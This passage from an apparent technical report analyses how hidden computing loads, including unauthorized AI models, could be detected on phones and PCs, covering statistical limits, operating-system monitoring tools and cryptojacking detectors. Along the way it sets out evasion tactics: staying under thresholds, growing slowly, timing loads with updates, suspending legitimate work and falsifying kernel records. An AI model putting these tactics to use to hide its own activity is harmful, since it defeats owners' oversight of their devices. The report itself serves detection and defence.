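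Statisticians measure this with the correlation between one day and the next, *r*, which is 0 for unrelated days and approaches 1 for nearly identical ones. In a simple model where each day depends directly only on the day before, the observer needs about (1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*) times as many days as if the days were unrelated. That is three times as many when *r* is 0.5 and nine times as many when it is 0.8.

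| Standard deviation of daily use | Independent days | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Wh | 9 days | 27 days | 81 days |
| 2 Wh | 144 days | 432 days | 1,296 days |
| 3 Wh | 324 days | 972 days | 2,916 days |

Even these figures understate the problem for long jobs. If a laptop takes two months to index its files, as one owner reported, those 60 days of data are closer to one independent observation than to 60.

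Knowing why the background load varies makes an extra load easier to detect, because *s* needs to include only the variation the observer cannot predict. Someone who knows that a phone is always busier on Sundays can compare one Sunday with another. A device's owner can therefore notice an extra load that a stranger with a power meter would miss.

### Not knowing what is normal

Random variation shrinks as the observer collects more days. Baseline uncertainty, which means not knowing what the average should be, does not.

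Suppose the observer knows only that the phone's normal average lies within *D* watt-hours of 2. With *D* at 0.3, a clean phone could average anything from 1.7 to 2.3, and a phone with a hidden load of 0.5 could average anything from 2.2 to 2.8. If the observer watches for ten years and gets an average of exactly 2.25, the phone could be clean with a normal average of 2.25, or affected with a normal average of 1.75. Watching longer would give a more precise average but would not help the observer tell these two cases apart.

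The two ranges overlap whenever the hidden load is smaller than 2*D, which is 0.6 watt-hours here. For a load below that limit, such as 0.5 watt-hours, no test based on the average can guarantee both to catch every affected phone and to clear every clean one, however long the observer watches.

The load can still be detected. An affected phone that normally averages 2.1 watt-hours a day would average 2.6, above the 2.3 maximum for a clean phone. If every normal level between 1.7 and 2.3 is equally likely, the hidden load pushes the average above 2.3 in five cases out of six. The intruder usually doesn't know the phone's normal level either, and would have to use much less energy to be confident of staying hidden. To keep the risk of exceeding 2.3 at 10%, the load could use no more than 0.06 watt-hours a day.

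The observer can also avoid the problem by starting to record before the intrusion. If the normal level is unknown but constant, the record shows a jump of 0.5 on the day the intrusion begins, and *D* no longer matters. Baseline uncertainty mainly hides a load that was already running when the record began, as on a secondhand phone, or one that starts at the same time as a change in the normal level.

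Software updates can also make an extra load harder to notice. An update that adds an AI feature or rebuilds the search index changes the normal level of activity, and earlier measurements can't show what the new level should be. This partly hides an intruder who starts in the same week, and an intruder already present can increase the load then. Waiting for the reindexing to finish removes the temporary part of the change, but it doesn't show how much of any lasting increase comes from the new feature.

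A hidden load that grows slowly can also escape notice if the observer keeps updating the definition of normal. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), lists this as a weakness of systems that learn normal behavior on their own, since an attacker can gradually train them to accept an intrusion. If the hidden load grew by 0.02 watt-hours a month, a system that compared each month only with the one before would never register a large jump, even though the load would reach 0.48 watt-hours after two years. Comparing each month with one old, trusted record avoids this problem until an update makes that record obsolete.

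### What radio engineers found

Radio engineers worked out much of this theory to let radios use vacant television channels. A radio must first check that nobody is transmitting on the channel, and the simplest way is to measure the total power and see whether it exceeds the receiver's own noise.

In *SNR Walls for Signal Detection* (2008), Rahul Tandra and Anant Sahai showed that this check has a hard limit if the noise power is not known exactly. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the signal divided by that of the noise. If the noise could be up to a factor *ρ* above or below its nominal level, a weak signal on top of the lowest possible noise looks the same as the highest possible noise alone, unless the signal's power exceeds *ρ* − 1/*ρ* times the nominal noise power. This threshold is the "wall". For an uncertainty of one decibel, a factor of about 1.26, the receiver cannot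 reliably detect a signal weaker than 46% of the nominal noise, however long it listens.

The argument for 2*D* also applies when the uncertainty is a percentage, but *D* then grows with the average. If an observer knows a phone's normal use to within 10%, *D* is 0.2 watt-hours when the average is 2 watt-hours and 0.6 when it is 6. A higher baseline does hide a larger extra load here.

*Eigenvalue based Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for Cognitive Radio* (2008) reports simulations of the effect. When the noise level was known exactly, the power detector improved as it collected more samples. When the noise level was uncertain by 0.5 to 2 decibels, extra samples barely changed the detector's chance of detecting a signal, and its false alarm rate went far above the 10% target.

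Looking at the pattern of a signal instead of its total power avoids this wall. One such detector uses correlations among the received signals and works without a known noise power. But Bollig, Disch and colleagues (2016), in *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing*, proved that it has its own wall if the correlation of the noise is uncertain. Someone looking for a miner's steady load among irregular bursts of indexing would face a similar difficulty, because they would need to know what patterns legitimate programs produce.

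### How much a careful intruder could take

In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) studied how much information a radio sender can transmit without a "warden" noticing that anything was sent. If the warden knows the noise level, the total amount sent unnoticed can grow only with the square root of the time available.

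The same reasoning applies to energy. A load that stays at three standard errors over *n* days uses 3*s*/√*n* watt-hours a day, or 3*s*√*n* in total. If *s* is 0.5 watt-hours, the intruder could take 0.5 watt-hours a day over nine days, for a total of 4.5. Over 900 days, it could take only 0.05 watt-hours a day, but the total would be 45. Watching for 100 times as long therefore allows the intruder ten times as much energy in total, though half of such intruders would still set off the alarm.

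The limit changes if the warden doesn't know the noise level. A sender can then keep up a constant rate because the warden lacks "a constant baseline of noise for comparison", as *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) explains. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) adds that the rate falls toward zero as the sender accepts less and less risk of detection. Similarly, the 0.06-watt-hour limit is small, but the intruder can draw that much energy every day indefinitely.

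*Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) notes that even a warden who starts out knowing nothing about the noise can measure it during quiet periods. The noise has to keep changing for the warden to stay uncertain. If a phone gets one large update a year, its owner has plenty of time between updates to learn what normal activity looks like. The owner may not have enough time if background features change every few weeks.

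### Where the comparison with radio fails

In the radio model that Bash, Goeckel and Towsley use, a louder background always hides more, even when the warden knows the noise level exactly. This is because random noise with twice the average power also has twice the standard deviation in its power readings. On a computer, the average load and its variation can change separately. A wake-word detector that runs all day raises the average but adds almost no variation, while an indexing job that runs once a month adds variation but barely raises the average.

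They also model the noise samples as independent and drawn from a bell curve. A device's daily activity fits neither assumption, because jobs last for days and a few very busy nights can account for most of the energy. The square-root law is therefore a rough guide to how quickly evidence builds up on a real phone, and the exact numbers won't apply.

A device's owner can also reduce the background, whereas the warden only listens and nobody can switch off the thermal noise in a radio receiver. The owner can pause indexing, turn off AI features or restart the device without its usual programs, which removes part of the background and the uncertainty about that part.

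The radio sender can only add power to the noise, but an intruder who controls a computer's operating system could suspend the photo analysis and use its energy for something else, leaving the daily total unchanged. *Hiding Information in Noise* points out that a radio sender could do this only by controlling the warden's source of noise. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) gives the more general result that a sender can communicate at a steady rate, even with no uncertainty about the noise, if the transmissions look statistically identical to silence.

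Unauthorized computing that replaced legitimate work would defeat any test based on total energy, no matter how steady the baseline was. But new photographs would stop appearing in search results, and an owner might notice that long before anything showed up in the battery figures.

### Why most alarms would be false

Because hidden loads are rare, most alarms can be false even when a detector rarely flags a clean device. Axelsson illustrates this with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. In a population of a million, the test would flag 99 of the 100 sick people and about 10,000 healthy ones.

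If one in 10,000 of a billion devices has a hidden load, testing each device once with the three-standard-error rule would catch half of the 100,000 affected devices, or 50,000. It would also flag 0.135% of the clean ones, about 1.35 million, so only about 3.6% of the alarms would be real. Running the test every nine days would produce about 55 million false alarms a year.

Axelsson worked through the same problem for a small office network that recorded a million log entries a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and gave a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless entries, only 66% of its alarms would be real. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless entries, that share fell to 2%. Drawing on studies of power stations and factories, he suggested that most operators lose trust in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

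Frequent testing increases the number of false alarms. The hospital monitor in *WattsUpDoc* classifies 17,280 five-second stretches a day. If it mislabeled 6% of the normal ones, it would give about 1,000 false alarms a day on one clean machine, unless it waited for several suspicious stretches in a row before raising an alarm.

A 3.6% chance is still far higher than the original 0.01%, so an alarm can be a good reason for a closer look. If the flagged devices went through a second nine-day test with the same error rates, it would catch 25,000 of the affected devices and flag only about 1,800 clean ones, so 93% of the second round of alarms would be real. That figure holds only if the errors in the two rounds are unrelated. A new laptop that set off the first alarm because it was indexing its owner's files will probably set off the second too.

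A higher threshold has the same weakness. With a threshold of five standard errors, a bell curve would produce fewer than 300 false alarms among a billion devices. After 25 days, when half of the affected devices would again reach the threshold, more than 99% of alarms would be real. But if one clean device in 10,000 started a long, innocent job during that time, there would be 100,000 more false alarms, and only a third of all alarms would be real.

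Large computer fleets have this problem in practice. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta monitors millions of servers for small increases in computing caused by faulty code. The paper reports that typical algorithms for detecting a change in a series of measurements would have a false positive rate of 99.7% in that environment, because failing servers, maintenance, spikes in demand and software updates produce similar changes.

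A detector can be useful even when nearly all the devices it flags are clean. In *The Company You Keep*, Truong, Lagerspetz and colleagues (2013) studied 55,278 Android phones and found known malware on 0.26–0.28% of them, depending on the malware list used. When they tried to predict infection from the other apps on each phone, only 1.07–1.37% of the phones they flagged were infected, but this was up to five times the rate from picking phones at random. They recommend using the method to choose which phones to examine with more resource-intensive tools.

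### Comparing similar devices

Apple, Google or a company's IT department can compare many devices running the same software, which largely solves the problem of updates. If an update raises the average energy use of 10,000 identical phones by 0.4 watt-hours a day, the administrator knows how much the new background work adds.

Suppose one of those phones went from 2.0 to 2.9 watt-hours a day when the average went from 1.8 to 2.2. The update accounts for 0.4 of this phone's 0.9 watt-hour increase, leaving 0.5 unexplained. Comparing the two increases also allows for the owner's slightly above-average use before the update.

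How suspicious the remaining 0.5 watt-hours is depends on how much the update's effect varies among clean phones. A phone with 50,000 photographs will do more reindexing than one with 500. If the increase typically varies by 0.1 watt-hours between phones, an extra 0.5 stands out clearly, but if it varies by 0.4, many clean phones will have an extra 0.5. Adding more phones to the comparison makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce this variation.

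In *Carat*, Oliner, Iyer and colleagues built an app for this kind of comparison. It collects occasional battery readings from many phones and looks for higher energy use linked to a particular app, phone model or operating system. Truong and colleagues used a modified version to compare infected phones with clean ones of the same models and system versions. After they removed outliers, phones with malware from one list averaged 6.56 hours of battery life, compared with 7.88 for clean phones. With the other list, infected phones averaged 7.88 hours and clean ones 8.27, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time.

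Even the clear difference between groups would help little in judging a single phone. The test statistic for the first list implies that a randomly chosen infected phone would have a shorter battery life than a clean one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the second list, the figure was about 53%. Much of the malware was adware or monitoring software, so a program that stole computing power for hours a day might stand out more. People who install malware may also use their phones differently, which would explain some of the gap.

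Meta gets far better results, catching increases in CPU use as small as 0.005%. Its servers are much easier to compare than phones. In millions of experiments, Wang and colleagues found that two servers differ about as little as repeated tests on one server if they share a machine type, processor design, operating system kernel and region, and have the processor's automatic speed boost turned off. Phones of the same model and system version still have different owners, apps, photo libraries and phone signals.

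The faulty code Meta looks for also affects every server that runs it, so the company can combine measurements from thousands of machines. But a hidden load on one phone in 10,000 barely changes the average across a whole fleet. If each affected phone used an extra 0.5 watt-hours, the average would rise by just 0.00005 watt-hours.

If daily use varied independently from phone to phone, a billion phones would be enough to detect even that. With an *s* of 0.5, the standard error of the fleet's average would be about 0.000016 watt-hours, and the increase would exceed three standard errors in one day. But a single popular app's update or a major football match could easily change the average by more than the increase. *SNR Wall for Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Using Generalized Energy Detector* (2017) derives the equivalent limit for radio, which remains even when several receivers with uncertain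 noise levels combine their measurements. The administrator is better off looking for individual phones that differ from the rest than for a change in the total.

That approach assumes that most phones are clean. If a share *f* of them carries the same hidden load, the fleet's average includes *f* × *d*, and an affected phone exceeds it by only (1 − *f*) × *d*. If one phone in 10,000 is affected, the difference is almost the full 0.5 watt-hours. If 90% are affected, the difference shrinks to 0.05, and each clean phone falls 0.45 below the average, so the clean phones look faulty.

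A program that came preinstalled on every phone of a model, or arrived in an update to all of them, would not show up in the comparison. To find it, an administrator would need a reference from outside the fleet, such as a few phones running a trusted copy of the software, or records from before the update together with a reliable figure for how much energy the new features should use.

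## What can the owner and the operating system see?

On some newer Windows PCs, the owner can see which programs are using the NPU. Phone owners mostly have to rely on each app's share of battery use. Per-app figures are still more useful than a total for the whole device, because the owner can ask whether a particular app should be running at all.

### Why names matter more than amounts

If daily use varies a lot, someone who sees only a device's total energy use may need weeks or months of records to judge whether it is too high.

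Attributing NPU use to individual apps removes most of that wait. A flashlight app doesn't need to run a neural network, so its normal NPU use is zero. If it uses the NPU at all, the owner has reason to investigate on the first day, even if photo indexing used ten times as much energy that night. The owner then has to find out what the program is and whether anyone gave it permission.

If the unauthorized work runs inside a program that has a good reason to use the NPU, such as a photo editor, the observer still has to check how much energy is used. But the observer only needs to compare it with that program's own history. If the editor's daily use typically varies by 0.05 watt-hours, an extra 0.5 watt-hours is ten times the usual variation, however busy the rest of the device is.

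### Task Manager's new columns

In February, Task Manager still showed only a total for the NPU. A user, Creed (2026), pointed out to Microsoft that Process Explorer, the company's more detailed tool for examining running programs, had no NPU information.

In an optional update on May 26, Microsoft added Task Manager columns for each process's NPU use, the NPU engine it is using and its NPU memory, according to *May 26, 2026—KB5089573 (OS Builds 26200.8524 and 26100.8524) Preview* (2026). Users have to turn on the columns by right-clicking a column heading. TechRepublic reported in *Windows 11 June Update Adds NPU Monitoring for AI PCs* that the June 9 update brought them to Windows 11 versions 24H2 and 25H2. In August, Microsoft told administrators in *Task Manager features for visibility into AI workloads* (2026) that the columns were available on "some newer devices".

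The memory columns help distinguish a running model from one that is only loaded. A process that holds NPU memory while its NPU use stays at 0% is probably keeping a model ready without running it. Windows IT Pro Blog's *Windows 11 Task Manager features for visibility into AI workloads* explains that an NPU built into the main chip has no memory of its own, so on most PCs the shared memory column is the one to watch.

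A process name may not be enough to identify what is using the NPU. One of the blog's screenshots shows NPU data for Python, a program that runs scripts. A student's homework and an intruder's model could both appear under that name, so the owner would have to find out which script was running and what had started it. Another new column shows which apps run in an AppContainer, a sandbox that restricts what an app can reach. An unfamiliar program using the NPU outside a sandbox deserves attention first, although many ordinary desktop programs also run outside one.

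A program can also run a model without appearing in the NPU column. Windows ML, the software Microsoft recommends for running models, switches to the GPU or CPU if it can't use the NPU. The NPU column then stays at 0% while CPU or GPU use rises. Task Manager doesn't show whether the CPU is running a neural network or doing other work.

Windows had much of this information before Task Manager displayed it. TechPowerUp quotes AMD's explanation that NPUs use Windows' existing system for managing graphics cards, including its scheduling and memory management. Microsoft's Windows Performance Recorder also logs which processes send work to the NPU and the chain of function calls behind each request. The toolkit needed for this logging dates from May 2024.

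In April 2025, an owner could not explain why the load on an NPU kept jumping between 0 and 80%. The owner could have traced it by downloading a developer kit, starting a recording from the command line and opening the resulting file in another program, but few home users would think to do that.

Security software can probably get the same data. An answer on Microsoft Q&A explains how a program can calculate NPU use from Windows' performance counters, and a security product could presumably also read the events that the recorder logs. That doesn't mean any product does. Microsoft's August notice recommends the new columns for troubleshooting, checking that models run on the intended processor, and improving battery life, but does not list finding intruders as a use. An administrator with thousands of PCs would need software that collects the data automatically, because Task Manager shows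 one computer at a time and mainly its current activity.

### Macs and phones

On a Mac, Activity Monitor lists each process's CPU use, which let owners trace slow computers to Apple's photo analysis. It has traditionally had no column for the Neural Engine. The command-line tool powermetrics estimates the Neural Engine's power, but it requires administrator rights and gives one figure for the whole Mac. Mac owners can therefore probably see about as much as Windows users could before the May update.

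iPhones and Android phones don't give ordinary owners a full list of running processes. Their battery settings list apps by the share of energy each has used. A hidden load of 0.5 watt-hours a day is easy to overlook in the phone's total, but it would look odd beside the name of an app the owner hasn't opened all week. These percentages are estimates, however, and they help only if the phone counts the NPU's work toward the app that requested it.

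Outsiders can learn more about Android phones than about iPhones, because manufacturers publish parts of the Android code that controls the hardware. Xin and colleagues say that Apple's closed tools limit what they can establish about its chips.

### What phone chips don't measure

Xin and colleagues read the published code for three phone chips: Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite, MediaTek's Dimensity 9400 and Samsung's Exynos 2400. They examined the kernel, which is the core of the operating system and shares out the processor and memory, and the files that describe the hardware to the kernel.

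On the Snapdragon chip, the kernel monitors how long the CPU waits for memory, and a separate system measures and caps the memory traffic of individual tasks, but neither covers the NPU. Android therefore can't limit the NPU's traffic even when it detects congestion. One remaining control adjusts the memory's speed to the load, but it takes about 64 milliseconds to react, while a screen that refreshes 120 times a second needs a new frame every 8.3 milliseconds. The Exynos code has Samsung's own settings for NPU traffic but no apparent general control that Android could apply to each app.

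Stutters rose 153% overall in the OnePlus 13 tests, but some apps had much larger increases. Discord stuttered nearly 18 times as often as usual. The CPU and GPU also lost 37–50% of their peak speed in benchmarks.

Yet the usual readings of CPU and GPU usage barely changed. The problem appeared in measurements that few owners see, such as the number of processor cycles spent waiting for memory, which rose to 3.8 times its normal level.

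An owner who checked only CPU and GPU use would see nothing wrong, even if the phone was visibly slow, and would probably blame the app on the screen. Google might blame the app too, because it uses slow rendering as a measure of app quality, which affects how easily people find an app in its store. A hidden model running on enough phones could make unrelated apps harder to find.

Stutter is a weak clue. A model that runs only at night causes none that anyone would see, and an intruder could also have the model reduce its memory traffic when other programs need the memory. Xin and colleagues built software called Sereno that does this for legitimate models. A small model drafts several tokens in steps of less than a millisecond, and the large model then checks them together. If the drafting steps take longer than usual, another program probably needs the memory, so Sereno stops drafting and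 reduces its own memory traffic.

Across 30 apps, an average of 6.21% of frames stuttered with Sereno running, compared with 4.91% with no model running. Sereno was also 26% faster than ordinary NPU software because drafting saves time. With social media apps on the screen, it ran about a fifth slower than similar drafting software that did not limit itself. An intruder might accept that slowdown to avoid being noticed.

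The same timing method might help a defender. Sereno's timings tracked memory delays closely, with a correlation of 0.86, and collecting them required no special hardware counters. If a phone ran a small, familiar model at 3 a.m. and the model's steps took longer than expected, something else would probably be using the memory. The timings wouldn't identify the other program, though, and nobody has shown that this method can find intruders.

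Xin and colleagues also report that MediaTek's Dimensity 9400 exempts its NPU from the limits that slow the CPU and GPU when the phone gets hot. If so, a hidden model could keep running at full speed while the owner's apps slowed down. But their evidence is a constant named THERMAL_APU_UNLIMIT in the code, which could be one setting among several. They tested only Snapdragon phones, and a heating test on a MediaTek phone would be more convincing.

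Despite these gaps, the operating system could still record which program is using the NPU, because some program on the CPU has to send the NPU its work, sometimes hundreds of times per token. Snapdragon phones don't measure how much memory traffic this work causes. That measurement would help keep the screen smooth, but the program's name would be more useful to someone looking for an unauthorized program.

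### Energy counters

Energy counters can measure how much energy each processor uses, but not how much each program uses. PowerBench, a tool from Cai and colleagues, reads counters on Qualcomm chips for the CPU, GPU, NPU and the chip as a whole. Each counter keeps a running total, like an electricity meter, so subtracting an earlier reading from a later one gives the energy used in between. If the NPU's counter rose by 1,800 joules between midnight and 1 a.m., the NPU used 0.5 watt-hours in that hour.

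Zou and colleagues, by contrast, write that commercial systems typically have no hardware for measuring the power of individual components. In their tests on phones and a laptop, they used an in-house monitor that measured the voltage drop across a resistor in each component.

Their statement is too broad as a description of the hardware, since Cai and colleagues read such counters on phones that anyone can buy, but it is close to true for owners. Cai and colleagues chose Xiaomi phones partly because they are easy to root, which gives users control over the phone that they normally don't have. Rooting made the power measurements possible. Even so, they report energy figures for only two of their four phones, both with the newest chip in the study. A phone's manufacturer could use these counters to look for hidden loads, but most owners can't.

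Rooting a phone to look for intruders weakens some of the protections that keep malware out of the operating system. It also usually requires unlocking the bootloader, which cuts off access to Gemini Nano, so the owner would lose part of the baseline they wanted to measure.

The NPU's counter also combines the energy of every program that uses the NPU. Cai and colleagues avoided this by disabling background services and running only the test program, which is impractical on a phone in daily use. Memory power is even harder to attribute to one program, because every processor uses memory. When Zou and colleagues ran a model behind an open web browser, memory power was 32% higher than with the model alone. They concluded that a model's power use is hard to separate from that of a memory-heavy app.

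The owner or operating system could also predict how much energy the known work should use and treat the rest as unexplained. To save energy rather than to find intruders, Zou and colleagues trained software on 300 artificial language models to predict a model's speed and power from its structure and the chip's clock settings. On real models, its predictions of speed, power and efficiency were off by an average of 6.5% on a high-end phone and 12% on a mid-range one. An error of 12% on 4 watt-hours of legitimate work is about 0.5 watt-hours, enough to hide the unauthorized load in the earlier examples.

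The counters would be much more useful alongside a record of which programs used each processor and when. If only the photo indexer used the NPU between 1 and 2 a.m., it accounts for all the energy the NPU used in that hour. If the counter rises much faster than its idle rate during an hour when the record shows no program using the NPU, the record is incomplete.

### One service, many apps

Process lists are least informative about system model services, which run one shared model for many apps. When a notes app uses Android's AICore to summarize a page, AICore does the computing, so a process list would show AICore no matter which app made the request. Chrome creates a similar problem on PCs, because a website can use the browser's built-in model while Task Manager shows only Chrome's own processes.

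The service can solve this problem because it can identify the app making each request. AICore has to track each app's requests to enforce its quotas, and Windows checks an app's identity before letting it use the built-in models. Either could log every request and attribute to each app its share of the energy used.

Such a log should count tokens as well as requests, because two apps that make the same number of requests can use very different amounts of energy. Suppose two apps each make 50 requests a day. One sends 1,000-token documents and gets 20-token labels back, while the other sends 100-token prompts and gets 400-token answers. At the rates Cai and colleagues measured for a model with 7 billion weights, the first app uses about 750 joules a day and the second about 8,000.

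The energy used to load the model is harder to divide. If three apps use the model in the next minute, the service needs a rule for splitting that energy among them. The app that calls the service may also be acting for another program. A keyboard that rewrites text would appear as the caller no matter which app the user was typing in, and Chrome would have to keep its own log of which websites used its model.

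A log kept only to enforce quotas doesn't help the owner unless the owner can read it. A list of the apps that used the shared model in the past week, with the number of tokens for each, would probably expose misuse better than a more precise reading of the NPU's total activity. The list would not cover an app that brings its own model, but that app's work should appear under its own name.

### If the intruder controls the operating system

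The operating system produces all of these records, so someone who controls it can falsify them. Malware with an ordinary user's rights can give itself a misleading name, but it can't easily stop Windows from listing it. Malware that controls the kernel can remove itself from the list, attribute its NPU time to the photo indexer and delete entries from a model service's log. It can also falsify the energy readings, since even PowerBench gets them through a driver in the kernel.

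The intruder still can't hide the device's electricity use from a meter at the wall outlet. If Task Manager shows an idle PC but the meter reads 40 watts more than the PC normally draws when idle, Task Manager is probably missing something. A laptop or phone needs a full battery for this test, because charging also draws power.

A wall meter measures only total power, however, so it has the statistical problems described in the previous section. A load of 3 watts could go unnoticed in the ordinary variation of a desktop PC, and an intruder who suspends legitimate work can leave the total unchanged. A busy and irregular baseline therefore helps an intruder most when the owner can't trust the list of programs. If the list is reliable, the owner can notice an unfamiliar name however much other work the device is doing.

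The owner can check a PC whose operating system may be compromised by starting it from a USB drive with a trusted one. If the PC had been drawing an extra 40 watts and no longer does, software on the installed system was responsible, although it could have been indexing files. Most phones can't start from another drive. Their owners can erase the phone and reinstall its operating system, which removes most malware but also destroys the evidence that it was there.

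## What does illicit cryptocurrency mining show about detection?

Detectors caught illicit mining most reliably when they recognized the type of computation, regardless of how busy the processor was. This worked because home computers rarely do so much of the arithmetic that mining requires for any other reason. Unauthorized AI, however, would do the same arithmetic as the AI features that come with a phone or PC, so a detector would need other clues, such as which program started the model and where its output goes.

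### The browser wave and what followed

Illicit mining, or cryptojacking, is the best-documented theft of computing from consumer devices. A mining program feeds one input after another into a hash function, which scrambles data into a number of fixed length, until a result meets a condition set by the currency's network. The first miner to find such a result earns new coins, so income rises in proportion to the number of attempts.

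Illicit mining earns very little per device. *An Application Agnostic Defense Against the Dark Arts of Cryptojacking* (Lachtar, Abu Elkhail and colleagues) cites an estimate of $1.7 million a month from 10 million victims, or 17 cents each. Criminals can accept so little because the victims pay for the electricity.

Coinhive, a service that opened in 2017, offered websites a script that mined the currency Monero in their visitors' browsers. Site owners could use it instead of advertising, and criminals planted mining scripts on sites they had hacked. The security company Kaspersky counted 2.7 million users who encountered miners in 2017–2018, up from 1.9 million a year earlier (Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues, *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, 2019). Browser makers then began to ban mining add-ons, and Coinhive closed in 2019, according to ForkLog.

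Mining malware is less common now but hasn't gone away. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q3 2025* reports more than 254,000 users targeted by miners in that quarter, and *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics* reports 213,003. Even if nobody were counted twice, four quarters at the higher figure would total about a million users, well under half the 2017–2018 total. Changes in Kaspersky's customer base could explain some of the fall. Kaspersky also found 6,067 new variants of miners in the second quarter of 2026, almost twice the previous quarter's number, but a new variant may reach very few people.

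These figures include only the miners that Kaspersky's software recognized, so they don't measure how many escaped detection.

Browser mining has also returned on a smaller scale. The Hacker News (2025) reported in July that the security firm c/side had found mining scripts on more than 3,500 websites. The scripts checked how powerful each visitor's device was and limited their load to match.

Other recent campaigns install ordinary programs. *New Malicious Campaign Delivers Vidar Stealer and Monero Crypto Miner* (Poireault, 2026) describes one that delivers a miner together with a program that steals information, so an owner who finds a miner may also have had information stolen, which is more serious than a higher electricity bill.

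Attackers already mine cryptocurrency on machines that run AI. Markovic (2026), in *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers*, reports that most of the affected servers ran AI tools such as Ollama, a program for running models locally. The attackers may have just wanted powerful machines reachable over the internet. We can't tell from the number of infections whether the servers' normal AI work helped hide the miner.

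### Why processor load was a poor guide

A miner can keep a processor busy for hours, so the obvious detector raises an alarm when the load stays above a threshold. In *Cryptojacking Detection with CPU Usage Metrics* (2020), Gomes and Correia argue that this would cause false alarms, because video calls, streaming and other demanding web pages also load the processor for long periods. They add that a miner can stay below the threshold by using less of the processor, though it then earns less.

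Lowering the load threshold catches more of the miners that limit their load, but it also flags more innocent pages. Gomes and Correia describe one earlier detector that used a threshold of 50% and another that used 30%. Both combined the load with other evidence, such as the web technologies a page used.

### Patterns across processor cores

Gomes and Correia tried to recognize a miner by how its processor load changes over time. They ran a miner at 20%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the processor's capacity, both while the computer was idle and while someone was using it. They also recorded normal use without a miner. They trained software on these recordings to distinguish mining from other activity, then tested it on the web's most popular sites.

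The laboratory results were excellent, but the detector did much worse on real pages:

| What the detector monitored | Miners caught in the laboratory | False alarms in the laboratory | Real pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One core for 15 seconds | 91% | 6% | 1,837 of 11,489 (16%) |
| One core for 60 seconds | 98% | 1.2% | 982 of 11,593 (8.5%) |
| Four cores for 60 seconds | 99.6% | 0% | 83 of 2,341 (3.5%) |

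The researchers checked samples of the flagged pages in the first two rounds and all 83 in the last, and found no miners. One page was an online game, and several others loaded a lot of content. A different learning method, slightly less accurate in the laboratory, flagged 25 of the 2,341 pages, and all 25 were false positives.

The study never confirmed a miner on a real page, so its results don't show what share of real miners the detector would catch. The finding of no false alarms in the laboratory is doubtful because the training data for the four-core version mistakenly left out the recordings made while someone was using the computer. Those recordings were probably the hardest to classify.

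The four-core version did use a real difference between mining and ordinary browsing, though. On an ordinary page, even a demanding one, the load is uneven and moves from core to core. A miner has an endless supply of identical work, so it keeps the loads on all the cores within one or two percentage points of each other.

Gomes and Correia add that mining gets harder to detect when other programs are using the processor, though they don't say by how much. Their detector measured only the combined load of everything on the machine, so the finding applies to that kind of monitoring.

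### Counting the instructions of a hash function

Lachtar and colleagues looked at the arithmetic used in mining. Hash functions scramble data largely with three simple operations on binary digits. A shift moves a number's digits sideways and drops those that fall off the end, while a rotation brings them back in at the other end. Exclusive or (XOR) compares two numbers digit by digit and marks where they differ.

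The researchers designed a processor that counts these instructions and tested the design in simulation. Each time the operating system switches programs, it reads the counter and adds the result to the total for the program that was just running. If a program runs more than 2.5 billion of these instructions in a minute, the user gets an alert.

A Monero miner executed about 5.7 billion of the counted instructions a minute. Among the everyday applications that the researchers used for an hour, an Instagram client had the highest count, averaging about 87 million a minute. The threshold is therefore far above normal use but less than half of a miner's full speed.

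In tests with 153 applications and benchmark programs, the method detected Monero and Zcash mining every time, with a false alarm rate below 2%. The only false alarms came from standalone encryption and hash functions running continuously, which could happen on a real computer when someone encrypts a large file. A miner running at less than about 44% of full speed would fall below the detection threshold. A second version, which covered more types of instruction and used machine learning, still detected miners slowed by 95%.

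This detector also uses a threshold, but it counts instructions that ordinary programs rarely execute. A game can load the processor as heavily as a miner and still execute very few of them.

The method needs circuitry that the researchers had to add to their simulated processor, and it assumes that the intruder has not taken control of the operating system. The tests covered only two currencies.

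### From the laboratory to antivirus software

Gangwal and colleagues got similar results using counters built into ordinary processors. These record events such as failed attempts to find data in the processor's fast memory. The researchers collected 30-second samples while mining 11 currencies and while running 11 other demanding tasks, including video encoding, a game, Skype calls and a machine-learning program. Their software distinguished mining from the other tasks at least 99.9% of the time, and five-second samples worked nearly as well.

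The researchers ran one program at a time and restarted the computer between samples, which made detection easier than it would be on a PC in daily use. A profile learned on one Intel laptop chip was also useless on a slightly newer one, so a security company would have to collect new profiles for each processor.

By 2022 a version of this idea was running on consumer PCs. Microsoft described how its Defender antivirus software used Intel's Threat Detection Technology, which applies machine learning to the processor's counters. The technology works on Intel Core chips from the sixth generation onward. Its machine learning can run on the integrated GPU, which allows continuous monitoring. The detector itself therefore runs inference in the background and adds a little to the PC's baseline activity.

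In Microsoft's main example, malware ran its mining code inside Notepad, the Windows text editor, and CPU use jumped to its maximum. Defender combined the counter readings with signs of tampering with Notepad and stopped the program.

Microsoft reported that during one week in July 2022, Defender found miners misusing legitimate Windows programs on more than 200,000 devices a day. This shows that the approach works at scale, but Microsoft published neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate, so Defender can't be compared with the laboratory detectors.

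Most later detectors combine more kinds of evidence. *Cybersecurity Approaches to Cryptojacking Detection* (Faieq and Rasheed, 2026) describes one for Windows that reads both CPU and GPU counters, and others that use eBPF, a Linux feature for observing programs from inside the kernel. It also tests three learning methods on 95,312 observations, about 15% of them from mining. All three were almost perfect when training and test data were chosen at random. When they trained on earlier observations and classified later ones, one of the three missed more miners, but none gave a false alarm.

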